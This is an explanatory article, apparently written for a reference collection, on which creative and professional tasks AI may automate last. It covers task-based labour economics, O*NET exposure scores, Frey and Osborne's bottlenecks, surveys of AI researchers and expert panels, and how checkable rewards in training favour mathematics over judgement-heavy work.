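# Which creative and professional tasks AI will automate last: forecasts and the evidence from writing, design and mathematics

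## What counts as automating a task?

Automation is the transfer of work from people to machines. For most of the computer age, economists expected machines to take over routine work first and to reach creative work, expert judgement and original research late, if at all. Large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from large amounts of text and then produce text or code on request, have upset that expectation. Since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, AI systems have moved into writing, design and mathematics, while people still do a great deal of physical work. Views on which creative and professional tasks AI will take over last differ widely, partly because people disagree about the technology and partly because they use the word "automate" for quite different things.

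### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Economists who study automation usually treat an occupation as a bundle of tasks and ask which of those tasks a machine can do, rather than whether it can do the whole job. A task is one unit of work with a recognisable result, such as editing a report. David Autor and two co-authors made this approach popular in 2003, and one of their findings shows why it caught on. As Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) recount in *Estimating Time Spent on Work Tasks*, American work shifted away from routine tasks between 1960 and 1998, overwhelmingly through changes in the work done within occupations.

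The usual list of tasks comes from O\*NET, a database that the US Department of Labor sponsors. Its *Task Statements* file contains 18,796 tasks, each belonging to exactly one occupation. *Supporting Statement Part B* (2018), which describes how the programme collects its data, says that the survey contractor samples employees at their workplaces for most occupations and recruits people with experience of the work for others. A task counts as "core" if at least 67% of respondents call it relevant and they rate its importance at 3 or more out of 5 on average. The rest are "supplemental".

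Graphic designers are a useful example because their tasks range from nearly mechanical to thoroughly social. O\*NET's *Graphic Designers* page lists 19 tasks, 17 of them core. Here are seven parts of a designer's work, each with the importance of the matching O\*NET task on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Piece of work | Importance in O\*NET |
|---|---|
| Resizing images for different formats | No entry of its own |
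| Preparing digital files for the printer | 86 |
| Generating new images with software | 87 |
| Arranging pictures and text, and choosing the type | 90 |
| Researching the audience for a project | 81 |
| Agreeing with a client what the design should be | 82 |
| Reviewing final layouts and suggesting improvements | 91 |

Any count of "tasks automated" depends on how finely jobs are divided into tasks, and the O\*NET database divides them fairly coarsely. For example, resizing images can fill a junior designer's afternoon, but it has no entry of its own. The nearest is preparing files for print.

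The survey behind the page also asked designers how automated their job was, and 56% answered "not at all", even though designers rate working with computers at 94 out of 100 for importance. Presumably those who gave that answer did not count software they operate themselves. That is a reasonable way to use the word "automated", though many studies of AI use it differently.

### How good is good enough?

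Suppose an AI system produces a logo. By the loosest standard, it has automated the task if a designer can make the logo usable, perhaps by redrawing two letters and fixing the spacing, in less time than it would take to design one from scratch. A stricter standard is that the client can use the logo without any edits. A third standard, usually stricter still, is that the logo is as good as an average professional's work, which someone has to establish by comparing the two. The strictest standard is that it is as good as the work of the best current designers.

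These can be met out of order, because "usable as delivered" depends on who receives the work. A café owner who would otherwise have had no logo may happily use one that an average designer would be embarrassed to send out.

The gap between the standards also varies by task. For resizing there is hardly any gap, because once an image has the right dimensions and is still sharp, even the best designer cannot do much better. For a logo the gap is large. For the client's brief it is hard even to say what should be graded, since an AI system might write a clear brief from a recorded meeting and the client might still feel that nobody had understood the business. So the claim "AI can design logos" means little until the speaker names a standard, unlike the claim "AI can resize images".

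Published measures sit at different points on this range. The best known, from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), is whether access to an LLM would let a worker finish a task in half the time or less at equal quality, meaning that the recipient would not notice or care that an LLM had helped. A person still does the task, so this test is closest to "usable after edits". Eloundou and colleagues judged that LLMs with suitable software could halve the time on 47% to 56% of all US work tasks. The Remote Labor Index, a benchmark from 2025, is much stricter. It tests AI agents, which are systems that carry out many steps on their own, on real freelance projects, and they succeed only if the finished work is at least as good as the paid professional's. At its launch the agents succeeded on 2.5% of projects, as *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) notes,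 and later models have done better. The two studies looked at different work, but much of the gap between their results comes from the difference in standards.

### Doing it, using it, losing work over it

Even with the standard fixed, three separate things can be true of a task: AI can do it (capability), people use AI for it (adoption), and paid human work on it shrinks (displacement).

Prescriptions show how the first two can differ. Eloundou and colleagues' data list authorising drug refills as a task that an LLM could speed up without extra software. Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found no sign of anyone using Claude for this in its usage records. The law may restrict such uses, or the task may need particular software or a human check. Across computer and mathematical occupations, they put the theoretical reach of LLMs at 94% of tasks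 and Claude's actual coverage at 33%. The second figure excludes use of other companies' models, so the true gap is probably smaller, though it would take a lot of such use to close it.

AI adoption includes different kinds of use. In a June report on what people make with Claude, Anthropic (2026) found that the median chat producing a blog post or article involved 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median session producing one in Claude Code, the company's tool for longer independent work, contained a single human prompt. Both count as using AI to write an article, but the first looks like working with an assistant and the second like commissioning the piece. AI use also doesn't always affect anyone's income. Only 13% of the conversations that produced creative writing were for work, and the personal ones included fan fiction, worldbuilding and poetry, much of which would never have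 earned a fee.

Whether adopting AI displaces workers depends on costs and demand. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, sets out the standard economic model, in which a firm gives each task to a worker or a machine, whichever is cheaper, but needs every task done before it can sell the product. The firm therefore has no reason to replace a designer with a capable system that costs more. A cheaper system lowers the price of the product, and customers may respond by buying much more of it, which can leave people with more work on the remaining tasks.

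A task that people still do can also limit how much the whole job speeds up, which makes it a bottleneck task. If client meetings fill a fifth of a designer's week and nothing shortens them, the designer can complete at most five times as many projects, however fast everything else becomes. Client demand, which no test of the AI can measure, then determines whether the trade needs a fifth as many designers or clients order five times as many designs.

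### What the evidence can show

Three kinds of evidence bear on these questions: forecasts, tests on tasks, and labour-market data.

Forecasts are the only direct evidence about the order in which AI will become able to do the remaining tasks. They record what informed people expect, and they are useful only if the question specifies a standard. It also matters whether a forecast is about capability or jobs. The US government projects that employment of graphic designers, at 265,900 in 2024, will grow by 1% to 2% by 2034, according to O\*NET. Employment could grow that much even if AI could do half of the tasks in the table above. The record of job forecasts is also discouraging. Massenkoff and McCrory recall that a prominent estimate once classed about a quarter of US jobs as vulnerable to offshoring, but a decade later most of those jobs still had healthy employment growth.

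Some task-based tests give AI systems real work and have a person or program judge the results. Others are trials that compare workers who use AI with workers who do not. These tests are the best evidence of capability, but only for the task, standard and model tested, and models change every few months. Testers also tend to choose convenient work. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that over 70% of the experiments they reviewed used simple, well-defined tasks. They also found productivity gains of 20% to 60% in controlled trials and 15% to 30% in field experiments, which suggests that some of the benefit is lost in real workplaces. In some of the trials, people may have handed in the AI's output unchanged, so the measured gains may reflect the AI's performance rather than the workers'.

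Labour-market data cover employment, pay, hiring and unemployment. Only this kind of evidence can show displacement, but it arrives late and rarely identifies a cause. Massenkoff and McCrory estimated that their method could detect a rise in unemployment of about one percentage point among the most exposed workers relative to the least exposed, so it could have missed a rise half that size. They found no systematic rise, but they did find tentative signs of slower hiring of workers aged 22 to 25. It is also easy to attribute too much to AI. A decline that began before a tool existed cannot be wholly due to that tool, and Frank, Javadian Sabet and Simon (2026) titled their paper *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*. Most of these statistics also count occupations rather than tasks, so a designer who has not resized an image by hand for two years is still counted as a graphic designer.

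### Exposure scores

Much of the public debate about AI and jobs rests on exposure scores, which estimate how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up. Most recent scores come from people or language models rating tasks from their descriptions, so they are closer to forecasts than to tests.

In Eloundou and colleagues' version, a task scores 1 if an LLM alone could halve the time it takes, 0.5 if that would require further software built on top of the LLM, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks, with core tasks counting double in the main results. Image generation counts as further software, so much of a graphic designer's score depends on the 0.5 value. Suppose a designer spends 60% of the week on layouts and images (0.5), 20% on audience research and copy (1) and 20% with clients (0). Weighted by time, the score is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.5. Scoring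 the layouts and images 0 instead would lower the result to 0.2, and scoring them 1 would raise it to 0.8.

AI's capabilities are the same in all three numbers, and only the credit given for unrealised potential differs. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) built a new index and found that this choice determines whether the index counts more or fewer exposed workers than the 2023 scores. They argue that no data can settle how much credit is right, because the question is how far unrealised potential should count today. They also state that exposure is not displacement, adoption or a forecast of wages.

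Exposure estimates depend nearly as much on how tasks are weighted and who rates them. Massage therapists look highly exposed if one counts tasks, because an LLM could help with 44% of theirs, such as keeping treatment records. But Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues estimate that those tasks take up 16% of a therapist's working time. When they weighted every occupation's tasks by time, 11 of the 25 most exposed occupations changed. Lund and colleagues describe a replication in which three newer models rated tasks using the 2023 rubric, and their average exposure estimates differed by a factor of 3.6.

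A ranking of jobs by exposure does not show the order in which they will disappear, partly because different measures give different rankings. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues list the five most exposed occupations under each of seven measures, and only one occupation, data entry keyers, appears on more than one list. One measure puts concierges at the top, another genetic counsellors, another survey researchers. Even a perfect measure of exposure would not give the order, because it would leave out what the AI costs, what the law allows, whether customers want more of the product, and whether the task will still exist once firms have reorganised the work. In 2023 GPT-4, acting as a rater, scored mathematicians as 100% exposed to an LLM with no added software. The score reflected GPT-4's estimate that an LLM could halve the time on every task in their O\*NET entry. Eloundou and colleagues cautioned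 that high scores of this kind do not imply that AI can fully automate the tasks.

They also warned that a list of tasks may leave out the tacit knowledge a job requires, which is know-how that people use but cannot fully put into rules. For example, an editor can notice that a sentence sounds wrong before knowing why.

A task is checkable if a person or program can judge quickly, cheaply and reliably whether its result is right. Writing a formal proof is the clearest example, because a computer program can confirm every step.

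## Which tasks have experts expected AI to do last?

Economists and AI researchers began forecasting how soon machines could do different kinds of work long before ChatGPT. Two sets of forecasts cover writing, design and mathematics in enough detail to compare with what has happened since. In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, of the University of Oxford, estimated how easily computers could take over each of 702 occupations. In 2016, 2022 and 2023 Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and her co-authors asked AI researchers to predict when AI would reach particular milestones. Both sets of forecasts put research mathematics near the end, but they differ over the arts. Frey and Osborne thought writers were about as safe from automation as mathematicians, while the researchers surveyed in 2023 expected AI to write a bestselling novel more than a decade before it proved a publishable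 theorem.

### Frey and Osborne's three bottlenecks

Frey and Osborne (2013) argued in *The Future of Employment* that automation was no longer limited to routine work, because programs that learn patterns from large amounts of data could already do some non-routine work, such as driving. They thought a machine with enough data could do almost any task unless one of three engineering bottlenecks prevented it.

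Frey and Osborne identified three bottlenecks to automation. The first was perception and manipulation, as in handling irregular objects in a cluttered room. The second was social intelligence, which people use to negotiate, persuade and care for others. The third was creative intelligence, the ability to produce things that are both new and valuable. Frey and Osborne thought the difficulty was getting a program to identify which of its new works were good. As with other tacit knowledge, people cannot state their creative values clearly enough to encode them, and those values vary between cultures and change over time. Programs could already produce new work. One called AARON had made thousands of drawings, which galleries had exhibited, and another composed music in the manner of particular composers.

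To turn the argument into numbers, Frey and Osborne sat down with a group of machine-learning researchers and labelled 70 occupations by hand. An occupation got a 1 if they thought computers could do every one of its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 otherwise. They chose only occupations they felt sure about. They then described all 702 occupations by nine O\*NET ratings that stand for the bottlenecks:

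- finger dexterity, manual dexterity and work in cramped spaces, for perception and manipulation
- originality and knowledge of the fine arts, for creative intelligence
- social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion and caring for others, for social intelligence.

A statistical model trained to predict the labels from the nine ratings estimated the probability that each occupation could be automated. Occupations that made up 47% of American employment had probabilities above 70%, which is the source of the often-repeated claim that computers threaten nearly half of all jobs.

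| Occupation | Probability in Frey and Osborne |
|---|---|
| Music directors and composers | 1.5% |
| Writers and authors | 3.8% |
| Mathematicians | 4.7% |
| Editors | 5.5% |
| Graphic designers | 8.2% |
| Interpreters and translators | 38% |
| Computer programmers | 48% |
| Heavy truck drivers | 79% |
| Proofreaders | 84% |
| Technical writers | 89% |

Technical writers score 89% and other writers 3.8%, although both turn knowledge into prose. Technical writers were among the 70 occupations that Frey and Osborne labelled by hand. They were labelled 1 (automatable), so their score partly reflects what Frey and Osborne already believed. Writers and authors, mathematicians and graphic designers had no label. The model gave them low scores because their ratings resembled those of occupations labelled 0 (not automatable), such as fashion designers. For mathematicians and other scientists, Frey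 and Osborne attributed the low scores mainly to creative intelligence. They expected computers to help these people rather than replace them, though they accepted that full replacement was possible in the long run.

Frey and Osborne tested their model a hundred times, each time training it on half of the labelled occupations and checking it on the other half. Given one occupation labelled automatable and one labelled not automatable, it ranked the pair correctly about 89% of the time. This is good evidence that the labels followed a consistent pattern, but not that they were right. The model's predictions also contradicted some of the labels. For example, the American Action Forum's *Understanding Job Loss Predictions From Artificial Intelligence* points out that Frey and Osborne labelled waiters as not automatable, but the model gave them a 94% probability of automation. The Forum also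 objects more broadly that choosing jobs on which all the labellers agree does not remove a bias they all share.

Frey and Osborne suggested reading their probabilities as a rough timeline, though they did not forecast employment and gave only a vague date of "perhaps a decade or two". Transport, office and factory work would be automated in a first wave. Progress would then slow, and a second wave would begin only once engineers had overcome the creative and social bottlenecks. On that timeline, truck drivers' work would be automated long before mathematicians' work, but in 2026 people still drive most trucks and AI systems are settling open conjectures. The forecast went wrong at least partly because Frey and Osborne assumed that somebody would have to write the creative values down. LLMs instead picked up a good deal of taste from text that people had chosen to write, publish and keep.

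### What AI researchers expected in 2023

Grace's third survey took place in October 2023, almost a year after ChatGPT's release, when respondents had seen what LLMs could do with prose. Grace and colleagues wrote to everyone they could find who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022, and 2,778 people responded, or 15% of those they reached. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) first reported the results, and Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published a revised version in a journal under the same title in October 2025.

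Each respondent gave dates for four tasks from a list of 39, so each task received around 250 estimates. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced labs could build, in less than a year, a system to do it, even if no lab chose to. Respondents thought that 33 of the 39 tasks would more likely than not be feasible within ten years. These included writing a hit song, writing a bestselling novel, folding laundry and building a payment website from scratch.

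Among the other six tasks, respondents gave 12 years each for working out the equations that govern a virtual world after spending time in it and for replicating a good machine-learning paper. They gave 17 years for wiring a new house, 19 for researching and writing a good machine-learning paper, 22 for proving theorems that today's top mathematics journals would publish, and 27 for solving a long-standing open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered prizes in 2000.

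Only the house wiring is physical work. The rest is research, most of it with checkable results. If AI automates checkable work early, these respondents had the order close to backwards. Presumably they judged the tasks by how hard they are for people, since far more people write songs than prove theorems that a top journal would accept.

Grace and colleagues also asked one group to name an existing occupation that would be among the last to become fully automatable, then sorted the answers into O\*NET's job families. "Computer and Mathematical" came first with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77, healthcare practitioners with 56 and management with 49. Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media came fifth with 39. The respondents were AI researchers, whose own work falls in the top category. They may have favored it out of vanity, or because they know the hard parts of their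 own job better than those of other jobs.

### Sixty-nine years between tasks and jobs

Grace and her co-authors asked in two ways when machines would outdo people at everything. Some respondents estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2047. Others estimated when every occupation would be fully automatable, meaning that machines could do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116. The researchers told both groups to ignore cases where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to consider feasibility rather than adoption.

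The forecast dates for machines doing every task and machines doing every occupation are 69 years apart. If an occupation is a bundle of tasks, the dates should be close together, because machines that can do every task can do every occupation. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, since 1,714 people answered about tasks and 774 about occupations, and the gap also exceeded 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

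Grace and colleagues do not know why the answers about tasks and occupations differ, but they suggest some possible reasons. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations followed questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and thinking about real jobs may have made respondents think of obstacles. In the preprint, they add that respondents may have pictured physical work when they thought of jobs but not tasks, or may have forecast adoption despite the instructions.

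The way the team combined the answers could also widen the gap. They fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves, counting "never" as 100 million years. If a fifth of a group says "never", the average probability among the rest must reach 62.5% before the whole group's average reaches 50%, which could delay the group's date by decades. This would explain some of the gap if "never" was a more common answer for occupations than for tasks.

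The forecasts depended on how the question was asked. Half of the respondents named the years by which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other half gave the chance for certain fixed years. For machines doing every task, the first group's forecasts reached a 50% chance in 17 years and the second group's in 34. The forecasts also changed between surveys. From 2022 to 2023, the date for machines doing every task moved 13 years earlier, while the dates for individual tasks moved an average of one year earlier.

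Dates this sensitive to wording are not much use for planning, and Grace and colleagues count the framing effects as evidence against the forecasts' accuracy. They add that their respondents are experts in AI, not forecasting, and only 7.6% reported having thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people. The order of the tasks should be more reliable than the dates, because the survey used the same two question formats for every task, and whatever adds years to one forecast probably adds years to the others.

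### Forecasts and outcomes

Three years on, we can check some of the forecast order. In this table, the forecast is the year by which the combined estimate from 2023 reached 50%.

| Milestone | Forecast | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A new song that passes for a popular artist's own | By 2028 | Not clearly met |
| A Top 40 pop song | By 2033 | Not clearly met |
| A novel on the *New York Times* bestseller list | By 2033 | Not clearly met |
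| Winning the Putnam, a mathematics contest for undergraduates | By 2033 | Met |
| Theorems publishable in top mathematics journals | About 2045 | Met by May 2026 |
| A long-standing open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2050 | Met in September 2026 |

Grace and colleagues note that in 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the equivalent of the Putnam for school pupils. Both contests use problems with known solutions, but AI systems have since solved open problems too. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made in 1946, The Decoder reported that month in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*. Such a result comfortably meets the standard of a top journal. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium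 Prize problem on the equations of fluid flow, according to *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026).

The hardest item on the list took less than three years instead of the forecast 27. Mathematicians had been no better at predicting it. A Scientific American writer who regularly asks them which Millennium problem will be solved next recalls experts saying that the one about fluids was centuries away from a solution. Mathematicians had only recently begun to name it as the likely next one.

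A forecast of a 50% chance by 2050 allows some chance of success by 2026, and the two mathematical surprises are so closely related that they should probably count as one. The order in which respondents expected AI to master the tasks is harder to defend. They expected it to be able to wire houses by about 2040, before it could do either piece of mathematics, but electricians still do that work.

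The creative milestones are harder to score. A blind comparison would settle whether AI can write a song in a popular artist's style. Listeners who know the artist well would hear AI songs mixed with the artist's own unreleased ones, and AI would pass if they could not tell which were which. The hit and the bestseller depend on buyers as well as on the work, so a publisher's marketing budget can put a mediocre novel on the list while an excellent one sells 900 copies. A convincing case would be a novel that a model wrote from a short brief, with no more human editing than a human novelist gets, and that sold to people who wanted to read it rather than to people curious about an AI novel. Someone would also have to keep records that prove how the book was written.

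A system that can meet these tests may well already exist. The survey counts a task as feasible if a leading lab could build a system to do it within a year, so the lack of a known AI bestseller does not show that the task is infeasible. A company that solves a Millennium problem would probably announce it immediately, but an author whose novel came largely from a model has good reasons to keep quiet, since readers and reviewers might think less of it. So even if AI had reached both milestones in the same month, the public would probably have heard about the mathematics first.

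### What the current panels say

The most detailed forecasts now come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts, including highly cited AI scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers. The experts answer monthly surveys alongside members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions.

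Progress in mathematics also came sooner than this panel expected. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance above 81% and another quarter below 30%. For 2030 the panel's figure was only about 20%, according to AIgazine's *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030*. The experts gave these answers in August and September 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), and the event came about a year later. One event that was given a 20% chance cannot show that a panel is badly calibrated. Still, the respondents erred in the same direction as those in 2023, despite having two more years of evidence.

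The question *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), on the forecasting site Metaculus, is about when an AI system working independently will solve one of these problems and have the proof published in a peer-reviewed journal. In mid-2026 the median forecast was December 2035, though from only 17 forecasters. Refereeing a long proof can take years, so the question could stay open for some time after an AI has solved a problem. Anyone comparing forecasts therefore needs to check whether each one is for finding a proof or for publishing it.

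The public expects slower progress than the experts on most of LEAP's questions. On FrontierMath, a set of math problems that might each take a doctoral student several days, the median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030, while the median member of the public expected 50%. The experts expect much slower progress than the heads of the leading AI companies, who have predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029.

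### Where economists and AI specialists part

In LEAP, the differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers are small and rarely statistically significant. Most of the disagreement is between individuals within each group.

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of the disagreement. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Respondents gave probabilities for three scenarios of what AI could do by 2030, then forecast the economy under each.

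In the "slow" scenario, AI writes literature reviews like a capable PhD student and handles half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day. In the "moderate" scenario, it can do almost all of the freelance software jobs that would take five days. In the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, including writing books as good as the 2025 Pulitzer winners and negotiating the contracts for them. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%.

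The 14% applies to the whole rapid scenario, which includes robots that can help in any home or factory as well as the books. Respondents had to choose the scenario that fitted best overall, so someone who expected prize-worthy novels in 2028 but clumsy robots until 2040 might well have picked "moderate". Systems also had to be as cheap and reliable as people before a capability counted. The answers are therefore poor evidence on whether writing or physical work will be automated last, but they do show how much specialists agree about the overall pace. The middle half of the economists gave the rapid scenario between 7% and 20%, and the middle half of the AI experts between 5% and 20%.

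The two groups disagree about how such AI would affect the economy. Assuming rapid progress, the median economist expects annual growth of 3.5% in the late 2040s, which would double the economy in about 20 years. The median AI expert expects 5.3%, which would double it in about 13. Karger and colleagues found that beliefs about the economic effects of capable AI explained more of the variation in the experts' long-run forecasts than beliefs about how soon it would arrive. Experts disagreed more within each group than between the two groups.

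Even in the rapid scenario, where AI can already do most cognitive tasks better than people, economists expect most adults to be working or looking for work in 2050. They forecast that the share would fall from 62% to 55%. Roughly half of the decline, equivalent to around 10 million jobs, would be due to AI, and most of the rest to an ageing population. Economists therefore expect AI to displace far fewer workers than its abilities alone might suggest.

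Karger and colleagues also asked economists to rank 43 groups of occupations by how fast they expected employment to grow between 2025 and 2030. According to HCAMag's *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force*, general and keyboard clerks and customer service clerks ranked last, and most of the economists expected employment in these groups to fall. Economists therefore expect the first job losses over the next few years to come in much the same office jobs that Frey and Osborne considered most at risk of automation in 2013, when data entry keyers scored 99%.

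### The last tenth, and a test from 1911

Few surveys ask directly about the very last tasks. The closest recent one is a LEAP question from April and May 2026 about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as a commercial system that could outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happened, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Combining the experts' figures gives a chance of about 40% by 2050, half of the 80%. The superforecasters' median date, on the same assumption, was 2047.

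The definition requires the system to win on only 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation. A graphic designer could still have a job after AGI arrived if client meetings made up the other 10%, and so could an editor if the other 10% was deciding which books to publish. LEAP's date therefore doesn't show which tasks would remain or for how long.

The panel's forecasts are also slowly moving towards earlier dates and larger effects. The experts' average rating of AI's likely impact by 2040 rose from 7.86 in mid-2025 to 8.06 nine months later, on a ten-point scale where 8 is a technology of the century such as electricity. In the same survey, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would be able to complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. AI had nearly reached that level before the survey closed, when the evaluation group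 METR measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years, according to *'It's Soon'* (The Free Press Journal, October 2026). By AGI he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has suggested a test for a kind of originality that a list of job tasks might miss, which is to train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. This differs from proving a famous conjecture, where somebody else has already posed the question, because Einstein had to decide that gravity needed a new theory and what sort of theory it should be.

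The test would be awkward to run because all later physics would have to be kept out of the training data. The text that survives from before 1911 is a small fraction of what current models are trained on, so a failure might only mean that the model had too little training data. The cut-off would also leave in some of Einstein's own groundwork, including special relativity (1905). A success would at least be easy to recognise, because physicists already know the answer. If a model proposed a new theory, they would have to judge whether it was worth pursuing long before an experiment could test it.

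## Why might checkable work be automated before judgement?

Long before LLMs existed, economists argued that expert and creative work would resist computers because people cannot tell a machine how they do it. AI researchers have a newer explanation, which is that developers can train a model to do almost any task if they can easily check the results. The explanations overlap, since work that nobody can describe is hard to check, but they make different predictions about mathematics. Finding a proof takes as much intuition as almost anything people do, which suggests that mathematics would be automated late, but checking one can be entirely mechanical, which suggests that it would be automated early.

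### Rules that nobody can write down

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". Driving was one of his examples, since nobody becomes a good driver by studying the theory of the motor car. For most of the history of computing, this limited what computers could do, because programmers had to spell out the steps of a task and could not do so when experts were unable to explain them.

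Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, built an economic model around this obstacle. They call a task "routine" if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules, as the Jacquard loom of 1801 did when it wove patterns from punched cards. How often people do the task doesn't matter. Millions drive through cities every day, but city driving was nonroutine because nobody could write the rules for it. The model predicts how cheap computers will affect four kinds of work.

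| | Routine | Nonroutine |
|---|---|---|
| Information work | Record-keeping, calculation: computers replace people | Medical diagnosis, legal writing, testing hypotheses: computers make people more productive |
| Manual work | Sorting, repetitive assembly: machines replace people | Cleaning buildings, driving trucks: little effect |

The prediction for nonroutine information work comes from the way the model describes a firm's output:

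output = (routine labour + computers)^(1−β) × (nonroutine labour)^β, with β between 0 and 1.

The model adds computers to routine labour, so a firm can swap one for the other. It multiplies that total by nonroutine labour, so more routine input makes each hour of nonroutine work more valuable. For example, a lawyer who can search the case law in minutes writes a better brief. The American shift away from routine tasks fitted the model fairly well. The shift was strongest in the industries that were computerising fastest, and there was little sign of it in the 1960s, when few firms had computers.

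In 2014 Autor named the obstacle "Polanyi's paradox" and described two ways round it. Engineers can simplify a machine's surroundings until it needs little flexibility, as in a robotic warehouse, or they can have the machine infer the rules from examples. He thought at the time the obstacles to automating work that needs common sense and creativity were still immense.

### What learning from examples changed

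The 2003 paper's other example of a nonroutine task, besides city driving, was reading the scrawled handwriting on a cheque. Computers now do both, though nobody wrote down the rules. Autor and his co-authors noted in a footnote that pattern-recognition programs, such as neural networks, were being developed but had played little part in the computer revolution. LLMs are neural networks, and they learn taste from text by predicting the next word repeatedly, with a training program correcting them slightly after each guess. Predicting how a good editor's sentence will end requires a model to learn some of what the editor knew.

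Polanyi's remark therefore no longer shows by itself that any task is beyond automation, but part of the argument still holds. Text records results better than it records judgement. A published novel contains the opening the author kept, but hardly ever the rejected ones or the reasons for the choice. Imitation also limits quality to some extent, because training a model only to predict what people would write doesn't reward it for writing anything better.

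Tacit knowledge makes work hard to automate, but the larger difficulty is that it also makes work hard to grade automatically. An editor who cannot say why a sentence is wrong cannot write a program that penalises such sentences. Mathematicians, however, can state exactly what counts as a proof, even though they often cannot say how they thought of one.

### Training on answers that a program can mark

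In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei proposes that how easily developers can train AI to do a task is proportional to how easily they can check the results. He calls this the "verifier's law". Many tasks are much easier to check than to do. Wei gives the example of sudoku, where a puzzle that takes an hour to solve takes moments to check. Other tasks take as long to check as to do, or longer. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them, and checking every claim in an essay can take longer than writing it. A person can invent a diet in a minute, but finding out whether it benefits people takes years.

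The mechanism behind the law is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which repeats four steps.

1. The model makes several attempts at one problem, say 16. They differ because the model chooses its words partly at random.
2. A program checks each attempt, by comparing the final answer with an answer key or by running the code that the model wrote.
3. Attempts that pass get a reward of 1 and the others get 0. The training program then subtracts the group's average. If 4 of the 16 attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25.
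4. The training program adjusts the model so that the successful attempts become slightly more likely and the failed ones slightly less.

The Chinese company DeepSeek made the method widely known with its R1 model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a simple check for mathematics, in which the model puts its final answer in a marked box and a rule-based grader compares it with the known answer. None of the four steps requires anyone to know how to solve the problem, so the model can get past the ceiling on imitation by finding methods that none of its examples contained.

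If all 16 attempts at a problem fail, or all 16 pass, each attempt's score equals the average and the model learns nothing from them. Developers therefore need many problems that the model solves some of the time, and a check that is practical to run on every attempt. A modest run of 10,000 problems with 16 attempts at each requires 160,000 checks.

Wei lists five properties that make a task suitable. People agree on what a good answer is, a check takes seconds, a computer can run many checks at once, the result tracks real quality closely, and answers can be ranked as well as passed or failed. His evidence for the law is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks researchers have proposed. This evidence is limited because, as Wei notes, a benchmark without the first four properties would be unlikely to become popular. Nearly all the famous benchmarks are therefore checkable, so they cannot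 show whether AI does worse on work that is hard to check.

### Two hundred tries and a flawed checker

Checking also helps after training. A system can generate many candidate answers to a problem and submit one that passes. Google's AlphaEvolve works roughly like this. Wei's example of a suitable problem is finding the smallest hexagon that will hold 11 hexagons of a fixed size. A program can measure every candidate, so it doesn't matter if nearly all of them are bad.

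If a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each try, the chance that 200 independent tries all fail is 0.98^200, or about 1.8%, so a system with a perfect checker succeeds about 98% of the time. If the checker instead passes every right answer but also 10% of the wrong ones, then 1,000 attempts produce, on average, 20 right answers that pass and 980 wrong ones, of which 98 pass. Only about 17% of the accepted answers (20 of 118) are right.

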